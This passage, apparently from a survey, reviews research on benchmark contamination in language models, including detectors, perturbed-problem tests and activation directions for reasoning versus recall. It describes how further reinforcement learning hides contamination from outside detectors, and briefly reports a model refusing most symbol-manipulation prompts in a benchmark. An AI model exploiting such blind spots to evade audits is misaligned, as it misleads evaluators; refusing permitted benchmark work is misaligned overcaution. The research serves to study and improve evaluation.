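| ZebraLogic, semantic | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
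| MBPP, semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 points, with similar gains on questions with and without duplicates in the training data. Accuracy on the control test stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that training on duplicates of some questions helps with other questions from the same test but not with related tests.

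The evidence that the gain is "shallow" is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the MuSR control test, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. On MBPP, where the control was another set of Python problems, semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points, so the improvement extended beyond one test. The traces may also have taught the model some of Claude's general skill.

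The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied this rate to MuSR. Three models trained on the mixture scored 10–11 points higher on the half of MuSR that was not duplicated than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference was due to the clean model getting worse during training. The rate was also realistic only for individual questions. Because the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, 5% of the training examples came from a single test, which is probably far more than in ordinary training data.

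### How further training hides contamination

If a developer trained a reasoning model on test questions, outsiders would need a detector that works on the finished model. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on two ways contamination could enter. In both, they trained a model on half the questions from each of six tests, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and checked whether the detectors could distinguish those questions from the other half.

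In the first route, the researchers trained an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a mix of clean and contaminated worked solutions, then gave it reinforcement learning on clean problems. Before the reinforcement learning, contamination had raised the model's average score by 8.8 points, and several detectors could find it. The basic predictability score had an AUC of 0.75, and LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, reached 0.89. After a short period of reinforcement learning, these fell to 0.61 and 0.80. After 156 training steps, fewer than some published reasoning models have had, the detectors that use no reference model were close to chance.

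The model retained what it learned from the contaminated data. After reinforcement learning, it still scored five points higher than a model trained on clean data at both stages. Extra training on clean worked solutions did not hide the contamination, so something specific to reinforcement learning had to be hiding it.

Wang and colleagues identify clipping as the cause, the same feature that Wu and colleagues used to explain the effect of random rewards. Wang and colleagues argue that the model's correct responses to unseen questions are more varied than those to seen questions and have more room to become likelier. Clipping limits the influence of the most unusual responses, so training strengthens the typical ones. This shrinks the difference between seen and unseen questions that the detectors measure.

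The paper's mathematical proof assumes that reinforcement learning uses the test questions themselves, but the main experiment used clean problems. The better evidence comes from training without clipping. With clipping, two training methods reduced the AUC of the predictability score to 0.58 and 0.61. Without it, the AUC was almost unchanged, at 0.74 and 0.73.

In the second route, the researchers trained four models that could already reason only on the contaminated worked solutions, as a last step before release. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but almost every detector performed close to chance. Even LiRA had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the model.

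The detectors probably failed for two reasons. An outside auditor has the questions and answers but not the traces used in training, so the detector can score only what the model writes now. More importantly, training raised the model's confidence on both halves of each test by a similar amount. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had absorbed knowledge and ways of reasoning that carried over to similar questions, and had not memorized particular traces. This resembles the MuSR result, in which both halves improved equally. If they are right, the detectors failed partly because they look for memorized text, which was not the main source of the higher scores.

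### Newer detectors

Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem for likelihood tests because it rewards the model for reaching a correct answer, not for predicting a given text. Tao, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a different signal in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025). They reasoned that a model rewarded for solving a problem tends to settle on one way of solving it.

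Their method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem and then to solve it again in a different way. At each token of both responses, it measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · log p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. If uncertainty rises and falls in the same pattern in both responses, the model has probably stayed on its old path, and the method flags the problem as seen. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, while likelihood tests ranged from 0.42 to 0.53.

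In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's internal activity changed when they blanked out key information in a problem or reworded it. They reported an AUC of up to 0.80 for telling seen problems from unseen ones, but used only 60 problems per model. The seen problems came from the model's training set and the unseen ones from AIME 2026, so a detector could do well by recognizing a problem's source. Zhang and colleagues showed that this effect can be large. The basic predictability score separated general questions from mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.95, although the model had trained on neither.

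Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark to avoid this flaw. They trained Olmo 3 on more than 2.5 million examples in three stages, ending with reinforcement learning, and set aside some examples at random for comparison. The best of the 13 detectors they tried had an average AUC of 0.558, and Self-Critique had 0.500. Almost all the signal came from the first stage, in which the model imitates worked answers. The best detector averaged 0.66 there and 0.50 after reinforcement learning.

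The amount of training data explains much of the difference from earlier results. One detector had an AUC of 0.93 when the model trained on 20,000 examples but only 0.52 when it trained on a million. Detectors therefore look much more accurate in small experiments than they would be on a commercial model.

Poor accuracy on single questions does not always rule out a verdict on a whole test. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of questions, m, that an auditor needs in order to detect contamination 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

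m ≈ (2.49 / (α · e))²

Here α is the fraction of the test that the model has seen, and e is the distance between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. An e of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. At that value, the auditor needs about 155 questions if the model has seen the whole test, but about 15,500 if it has seen a tenth of it, far more than most tests contain. The formula is only a rough guide, because in their trials it was unreliable when it gave small sample sizes. But it shows why a finding of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless the auditor also reports how much contamination the test could have detected.

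### From exposure to recall

Experiments that train a model on only half of a test come closest to measuring recall. After training on exact copies of half of MBPP, Olmo 3 solved 63.0% of the copied problems and 48.8% of the others. If the halves were equally hard, the model solved about 14 of every 100 copied problems because it had seen them. The experiment does not show which ones, or whether the model recalled a whole program or only the idea behind it. On MuSR, scores on the two halves differed by less than one percentage point, so almost none of the improvement came from recalling the answers to individual questions.

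Nobody can compare a commercial model with a copy trained on clean data, because no such copy exists. The completion test can still show exposure to test questions, as it did for Qwen and MATH-500, and a much lower score on newer questions of similar difficulty would suggest that the exposure helped. Neither result shows how the model reached a particular answer.

A failure to detect contamination is equally hard to interpret. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models do about as well on passages they have not seen as on passages they have, and takes this as a sign of generalization and reasoning. This could reasonably explain the results on unseen passages, but the models may still have recalled the seen ones. Researchers can learn more about a single answer by altering the question so that the stored answer is no longer correct.

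## Perturbed problems: changing the question to expose recall

A perturbed problem is a known problem altered so that a recalled answer differs from a derived one. Researchers can run this test without access to a model's training data or weights, so they can use it on any commercial model.

### Two kinds of edit

In a well-known riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. This is possible because there are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. An edit can change only the wording, for instance by asking how three fish can be enough for two sons and two fathers to eat one apiece, and the answer is still three people. An edit can also change the meaning, as in the version *The Riddle Riddle* uses, which has four fish and where the answer is simply that four people went fishing.

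| Edit | Recalled answer | Derived answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning (three fish, new wording) | Three people, or an error if the new wording no longer works as a cue | Three people |
| Changes the meaning (four fish) | Three people, which is now wrong | Four people |

A wrong answer suggests recall most strongly when it is the old answer to the new question. If a model explains the four fish by saying that only three people went, one fish is left over, and the mistake most likely comes from the original riddle. Other wrong answers are weaker evidence, because the model may have tried to solve the new problem and failed.

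A correct answer to a perturbed problem does not by itself show that the model derived it. If only the wording changed, the model could have either recalled the answer or derived it. Changing the meaning rules out recall of the old answer, but the model may still have filled in a familiar template. An edit is therefore more informative when less of the old solution still works.

### New numbers in old problems

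The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only the numbers could lower a model's accuracy significantly, and that adding irrelevant numerical information lowered it by up to 65% in some models. Many readers took this as evidence that the models were filling in memorized templates.

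Some newer models do much better. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* gives these scores, in per cent, for three models from 2025 and 2026:

| Model | New names and numbers | With an added clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning setting | 78.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning setting | 26.4 | 10.5 |

GPT-5.4 must have calculated most of its answers, unless the altered problems have also leaked into training data. The lower scores are harder to interpret because the comparison leaves out the original problems, so we can't tell how much the new numbers lowered accuracy. Gemini 3's 26.4% is also suspiciously low. In *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Gemma3-4B, a far smaller Google model, solved 84.6% of the original GSM8K problems. Gemini 3 may have lost marks for the format of its answers or for some other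 reason unrelated to recall.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied several kinds of edit to the same 100 problems. Distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, the weakest model. The stronger models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also handled most changes of format and wording.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used new numbers to test what a trace adds. They gave 250 school problems in 11 languages to three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, which could solve some of the problems without writing a trace. The models might have done the calculation internally, or they might have memorized the answers, since the problems come from GSM8K.

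To find out which, the researchers took the problems that a model had solved without a trace at least once in ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem to make the old answer wrong, then counted the problems for which the model still gave that answer at least once in ten new attempts. Averaged over the 11 languages, the largest model repeated the old answer for about 33% of the problems when it answered without a trace and 20% when it used one. When the researchers changed only the wording, the same model found the correct answer for 85% of the problems without using a trace and 95% with one.

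The rates at which models repeated old answers probably overstate recall. About 10% of the edits did not change the answer, so even a perfect model would appear to repeat the old answer about 10% of the time. Ten attempts also give a model many chances to produce the old answer by coincidence. But the researchers' conclusion that the models mostly recalculated is less secure than it sounds, because they did not report how often the models found the new answer. A model that stops giving the old answer may give a different wrong one.

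The reasoning trace reduced the share of old answers for all three models in all 11 languages. If traces worked mainly by retrieving stored answers, they should have raised that share. This counts against the strong form of the retrieval-cue hypothesis for school arithmetic, although the trace may still have helped the models recall the right method.

### Edits that call for a different method

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the old method valid, so it cannot show whether a model would notice when that method no longer applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve mathematically trained annotators wrote two variants of each problem. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while a hard edit changes about as little text but makes the old method fail. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five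 of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Simple edits made almost no difference to the scores of o1-mini and Gemini, both reasoning models. Hard edits lowered every model's score, but the annotators wrote those problems to require more advanced mathematics, so the drop doesn't measure memorization, and the models' errors are more informative.

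In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The goal is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can have any of the ten seats, and the other two can take the neighbouring seats in two ways, which makes 20 favourable choices and a probability of 20/720, or 1/36.

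Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, its trace mentioned that the presenters had a set order, but the model then required only that the three people sit together and gave the old answer, 1/12.

A model can also recall part of an old problem without recalling its answer. In another pair, the original problem asked for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The altered version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest solution. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini correctly derived the new solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both, as the original problem had asked. A test that looks only for the old answer would miss this kind of recall.

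Exact repeats of the old answer made up less than 10% of the errors on hard edits for 15 of the 18 models. Huang and colleagues also read 20 sampled errors and judged that memorization caused about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They counted as memorization cases where a model ignored a changed condition or applied the old technique without checking that it still worked. These estimates are rough because the sample is so small, and a careless reader who had never seen the original problem could make some of the same mistakes.

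The researchers also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on simple edits. On hard edits, it corrected many errors but also misled models into new ones, so most gained less than five percentage points. Showing a model a superficially similar problem can therefore cause errors, and a reasoning trace that recalls such a problem might do the same.

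In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses on much easier problems. Their test, RoR-Bench, pairs children's puzzles and brain teasers in Chinese with versions in which changing a few words changes the solution. In one original, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres per hour. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

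On 158 text puzzles, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.5% on the originals to 22.7% on the altered versions, and OpenAI o1's fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. The average loss across 23 models was about 52 percentage points. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve, which somewhat exaggerates the loss but can hardly explain a gap this large.

The models might have taken the changed words for a misprint and answered the question they thought the user meant. To test this, the researchers added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow them literally. The score on altered puzzles rose from 29.9% to 41.0% for o1, but only from 22.7% to 26.3% for DeepSeek-R1, so assuming a misprint explains part of o1's loss and little of DeepSeek-R1's. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 81.9% to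 44.4%. The researchers found that it often made models too strict about ordinary wording. For example, they refused to say whether a game was fair until someone defined "fair".

The researchers tested two models with and without a trace, and the results fit the retrieval-cue hypothesis better than the school arithmetic results do.

| Model | Original, no trace | Original, with trace | Altered, no trace | Altered, with trace |
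|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 80.0% | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7% | 81.9% | 21.4% | 23.8% |

The trace helped more with the familiar puzzles than with the altered ones, which would be expected if it mainly led the models to known solutions. But the gap may also arise because many altered puzzles require little calculation. Once a reader sees that the cars are driving apart, there is nothing left to work out, so a trace can help only if it leads the model to detect this.

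This may explain why traces reduced the number of old answers in the multilingual experiment but made little difference here. In that experiment the old method still worked, and a trace let the models apply it to the new number. In RoR-Bench the models had to reject the old method, and writing more steps did not reliably lead them to reject it. All the models in RoR-Bench and *MATH-Perturb* date from early 2025 or before, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current systems.

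### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* tested more recent models on 30 pairs like the fishing riddle. Each pair has an original riddle that needs an unusual reading and an altered version that needs only a plain one. Nine models answered each question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
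| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. More than half of people's errors on the original riddles came from the opposite mistake, reading the question too literally.

The human results are useful mainly as a check on the questions. People solved four-fifths of the altered riddles, so the models' failures cannot be due to hard or unclear questions. The results do not show that people resist a misleading memory better than models do, because few participants seem to have known the riddles, and the researchers excluded the eight responses in which someone had seen one before. A fairer comparison would test people who know the originals by heart.

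Some altered riddles have more than one reasonable answer. In another original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The simplest answer is that Monday follows Sunday, but the horse could still be called Sunday. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but changed this when they saw such responses. The table uses the more generous scoring. The models' scores also fell by a large amount under the strict scoring.

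To measure recall, the researchers gave models the first 40% of each original riddle and scored how closely their completions matched the real text. Wu and colleagues had used the same test on mathematics questions. When a model's completion score was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original riddle were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 50% chance on each version would move to about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered one.

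Because success on the two versions moves in opposite directions, this is stronger evidence of recall than a fall in accuracy alone. If a model were better at some riddles than at others, its success on both versions should rise together. But the result is still a correlation. The most widely copied riddles may also be the most typical in style, and a typical style could make a model look for a trick even if it did not remember the answer. The researchers recorded whether a model used a trick, but not whether it was the trick from the original riddle, so some of the errors may come from a general habit of looking for tricks in riddles.

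A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered versions and Claude only 34.6%. None of the models used its reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, so it is unclear whether a longer trace would have helped them notice the change.

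### The same question in new words

Rewording a question without changing its meaning tests whether a model depends on familiar wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) applied two such edits to 100 questions from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o reworded each question and also wrote an indirect version that described the main person or thing instead of naming it, as a question might say "the author of *Hamlet*" instead of "Shakespeare".

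Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the reworded ones and 54.5% on the indirect ones, but results varied widely by model. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 69.8% on the reworded questions and 68.8% on the indirect ones, while GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the reworded questions and scored 59.4% on the indirect ones. Accuracy fell most on law and ethics questions, by almost 20 points each.

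Reddy and Karmakar attribute the losses to reliance on memorized wording, but the experiment is too weak to establish this. An indirect question adds a step, because the model must first work out what the description refers to. The exact wording of a legal question often matters, so a paraphrase can accidentally change the right answer. GPT-4o may have gained because it wrote the paraphrases itself. The data also seem to have problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the scoring missed many of its answers. The breakdown by subject implies an average of 66.0% on the original questions rather than 61.5%, although both figures cover the same questions and models.

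Refusals can look like failures as well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presented problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in 13 altered forms, some of which distorted the text or encoded it visually. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% in accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal gives no evidence about whether the model had memorized the problem, so researchers should count it separately from a wrong answer. Some open models, including Qwen3, fell to zero on certain distortions. They may have been unable to read the text, since all the models did fairly well when the edits only replaced words.

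The most direct test of recall removes the information needed to solve the problem. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this with security challenges in which a model must analyse a compiled program to find a hidden string, called a flag. Many of these challenges have solutions online. The researchers gave models only the written description of each challenge, without the program or any tools.

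The 88 challenges came from two collections. On the 27 from picoCTF, a competition for school students, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for two (7.4%). It is hard to see how a model could do that without having seen the flags. In 25.9% of cases, its answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. GPT-5 had the same rate of partial matches but produced no complete flags. Partial matches are weaker evidence, because a model might guess four characters correctly if the flag contains words from the description. On the 61 harder challenges from NYU-CTF, no model produced a complete flag, and at most 3.3% of the answers matched partially.

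The researchers then restored the files and renamed or reworded challenges that a model had already solved.

| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, reworded | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that models rely partly on familiar names and descriptions but also do real analysis. The evidence for real analysis is more convincing. Each model ran only once on each version, and the researchers selected challenges that it had already solved, so it would have failed some of them the second time even without any edits. For example, a model with an 80% chance of solving each of 50 challenges would solve about 40 on the first run. If it repeated those 40 unchanged, it would solve only about 32, an apparent loss of 20%.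 Rerunning the original challenges as well as the edited ones would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

This could explain why the losses were larger on NYU-CTF, where the models had shown almost no recall of the flags. Its challenges are harder, so success on them is probably less reliable. The edits also left the flags unchanged, so a model could still be right by submitting a memorized flag. A more direct test would replace the flag inside each program and count how often the model submitted the old one.

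### Separating recall from difficulty

A model that has memorized nothing will still do worse on an altered problem if it is harder than the original. An edit can also make a problem easier. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues reversed problems by hiding one of the given numbers, stating the original answer, and asking for the hidden number. Reversing the problem about Janet's ducks would mean stating that Janet earns $18 and asking how many eggs the ducks lay.

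The effect differed between models and sets of problems. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination but rose from 69.0% to 74.2% on MATH-500. On the 2025 examination, Gemma3-27B's score rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. Models sometimes gave the old answer to a reversed problem. This suggests recall, but they could also have copied the old answer from the new question, which contains it.

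Zhao and colleagues also found that models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems. They argue that if difficulty alone caused the failures, different families would fail on the same problems too, so shared training data or memorized answers may be involved. But models in the same family also have similar designs and abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

A control group can separate the two causes. The researchers write new problems that are as hard as the public ones, keep them private, and edit both sets in the same way. To check that the sets are equally hard, they can give them to people who have seen neither, or to an older model whose training ended before the public set appeared. Suppose that a model then gets these invented scores:

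| Problems | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 52% |
| New and equally hard | 78% | 60% |

The new problems, which the model cannot have memorized, lose 18 points when altered, so 18 of the 38 points lost on the public problems are due to the edit making them harder. Testing only the public problems would not separate this effect from memorization. The other 20 points come from familiarity with the public problems, which raised the score on the originals by 12 points (90 − 78) and lowered it on the altered versions by 8 (60 − 52). This calculation works only if the edit is equally demanding in both sets. Phan and colleagues, who had GPT-5 rewrite GSM8K problems, kept only the rewrites whose question and answer were consistent, which guards against losses from faulty questions.

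*MATH-Perturb* contains a rough version of such a control. The MATH problems are split into a training set, which developers may use, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out of training. Huang and colleagues edited 164 problems from the training set and 115 from the test set. Two models specialized in mathematics show very different patterns on simple edits that keep the original method.

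| Model | Training set, original | Training set, simple edit | Test set, original | Test set, simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3% | 42.1% | 27.0% | 27.8% |

After the edits, MetaMath-13B lost 25 points on the training problems, while its score on the test problems rose slightly. The edits therefore did not make the problems harder in general, and most of the model's success on the original training problems probably depended on having seen them. Mathstral-7B also scored higher on the training problems than on the test problems, but almost all of that gap remained after the edits. The training problems may have been easier for it, or it may have learned methods from them that still worked when the answers changed.

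## Looking inside the model and back to the training data

Testing a model on altered problems can reveal recall only through its answers. Researchers with the weights can also measure the network's internal activity as it answers, and those with the training data can look for the documents an answer depends on.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the same for every question, while its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text. A transformer represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In every layer, two components each compute an update and add it to the vector. One is attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other is a small network that processes each token separately. After layer l, the vector is

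h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

where a is the update from attention and m is the update from the small network. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. They can read it at any layer, or change it and let the model continue from the altered numbers.

### A direction between reasoning and recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between models' activations on questions that need reasoning and on questions that need recall. They used four families of models: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. School word problems from GSM8K counted as reasoning questions, and factual questions from PopQA counted as recall questions. GPT-4o scored each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set covering many subjects, from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and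 the researchers split the set at 0.5.

They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, just before the model began its answer. At each layer, they then subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean of h over reasoning questions) − (mean of h over recall questions)

The resulting vector, r, points from the typical recall question towards the typical reasoning question. To place a new question along this direction, they divided r by its length to get r̂, then calculated the projection r̂ · h by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the products.

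Real vectors are long, but an invented example with two numbers shows the arithmetic. If the average is (5, 2) for reasoning questions and (1, −1) for recall questions, then r is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). The reasoning average has a projection of 5.2, and the recall average has a projection of 0.2. A new question with activations (4, 2) has a projection of 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which puts it close to the reasoning questions.

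In all four model families, the direction separated the two groups of questions across languages and subjects. For the MMLU-Pro questions, the projections rose with GPT-4o's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. Programming tasks fell near the boundary, which Hong and colleagues think suggests that these tasks need both abilities.

To test whether the direction affects the answers, the researchers changed the residual stream while the model was running. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction, and ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

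steering: h′ = h + α · r

ablation: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) · r̂

In the example, steering with α = 0.1 changes (4, 2) to (4.4, 2.3). Ablation changes (4, 2) to (0.48, −0.64), which has a projection of zero. In the main experiment, the researchers steered towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall half | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | GSM8K |
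|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Steering never lowered a score in this experiment, but this is less impressive given that the researchers chose the strength α that worked best on a separate set of questions, and a strength of zero would have left the model unchanged. The gains on GSM8K and PopQA are also mostly small. In a follow-up on 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose projections disagreed with GPT-4o's label, steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But a score of zero can only go up, and on multiple-choice questions almost any disturbance will correct some wrong answers by chance.

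### The kind of question or the source of the answer

A direction that separates reasoning questions from recall questions does not necessarily separate derived answers from recalled ones. Hong and colleagues count every GSM8K problem as reasoning, but a problem is still a word problem full of numbers even if the model has memorized it and its answer. They also measure before the model has written anything, so the measurement cannot reflect what happens in the trace.

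Labelling a question as recall doesn't establish whether an answer to it was remembered or derived, as one of their own examples shows. A sound wave of frequency f travels through air at speed v, and the question asks for the speed of a wave of frequency 4f. GPT-4o labelled this a recall question. LLaMA3-8B first reasoned its way to v/4, and after steering towards recall it correctly answered v. But a physics student could answer the same question either by remembering that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency or by working it out.

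The best evidence that the direction is related to how a model finds its answers comes from GSM-Symbolic, which contains versions of GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Steering models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals, and slight steering (α = −0.05) even raised accuracy on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had met GSM8K in training and answered some of it from memory. That is reasonable, but the new versions may simply be harder, and steering that weakens a model in general will lower accuracy more on problems it can barely solve. It would help to know whether the originals that a model still solved after steering were the same ones for which it repeats the old answer when the numbers change.

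In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how much of the separation simpler features of the questions could explain. Nabi calculated the direction for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, using 200 reasoning questions from MATH-500 and GSM8K and 200 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% | 0.66 |
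| Words in the question | 96.0% | 0.99 |
| Projection onto the direction | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| All 1,024 numbers | 99.8% | 1.00 |

A single direction worked as well as the whole vector, which supports the basic finding of Hong and colleagues. But a program that used only the words in each question, without access to the model, assigned questions to the right group 96% of the time. The activations may therefore mostly reflect that one group of questions is about numbers and the other about people and places. In an earlier comparison, before Nabi matched the two groups for length, length alone gave 96.5% accuracy.

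A better experiment would compare questions of the same kind. Training a model on half of a test set, as in the contamination experiments with Olmo 3, gives seen and unseen questions from the same source. If the direction reflects recall, it should distinguish the questions the model can answer only because it has seen them from the rest.

### Does the direction survive further training?

*Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiRL, a training method that uses the direction separating reasoning from recall. DiRL calculates the direction once, before reinforcement learning, and then projects the average activations of each response onto it. A correct answer normally earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. DiRL adds a bonus for responses on the reasoning side that would change the model in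 a way the other responses would not. It reduces the reward for responses on the recall side, most of all for those least like the reasoning responses.

On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-4B scored 18.3% with DiRL, compared with 10.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On GSM-Symbolic, it scored 93% with DiRL, compared with 80% and 85% for two other methods that reward varied responses. DiRL seems to work, but these scores don't show that it works by discouraging recall, since GSM-Symbolic scores also rise when a model gets better at arithmetic. DiRL also raised the share of responses on the reasoning side, but this doesn't show it either, because DiRL rewards those responses.

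The responses on the recall side are also unlikely to be mostly recalled answers. After a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained with DiRL, 60% of its responses to the 2025 examination were still on that side, but only 7.3% of its answers were correct. Most of the responses that the method counts as memorization must therefore have been wrong. Those responses could still contain formulas recalled from training and misapplied, which is closer to what the researchers meant by memorization. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the MATH problems used for the direction, giving low scores to problems that need only the direct use of a formula.

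DiRL also relies on the direction staying useful as the weights change. Nabi tested this by calculating the direction separately for Qwen3-0.6B and for a version that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only 0.453 over the model's 28 layers, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees, and was 0.173, or about 80 degrees, in one middle layer. Yet the direction recalculated for the further-trained version still separated the two groups of questions perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00.

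Xia and colleagues found that the direction barely moved during training, turning by 5.75 degrees for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.86 degrees for Qwen3-4B. They also tested the original direction on the trained models, which is more relevant to their purpose. Its accuracy at sorting questions went from 92.6% to 92.4% for the smaller model and stayed above 84% for the larger one.

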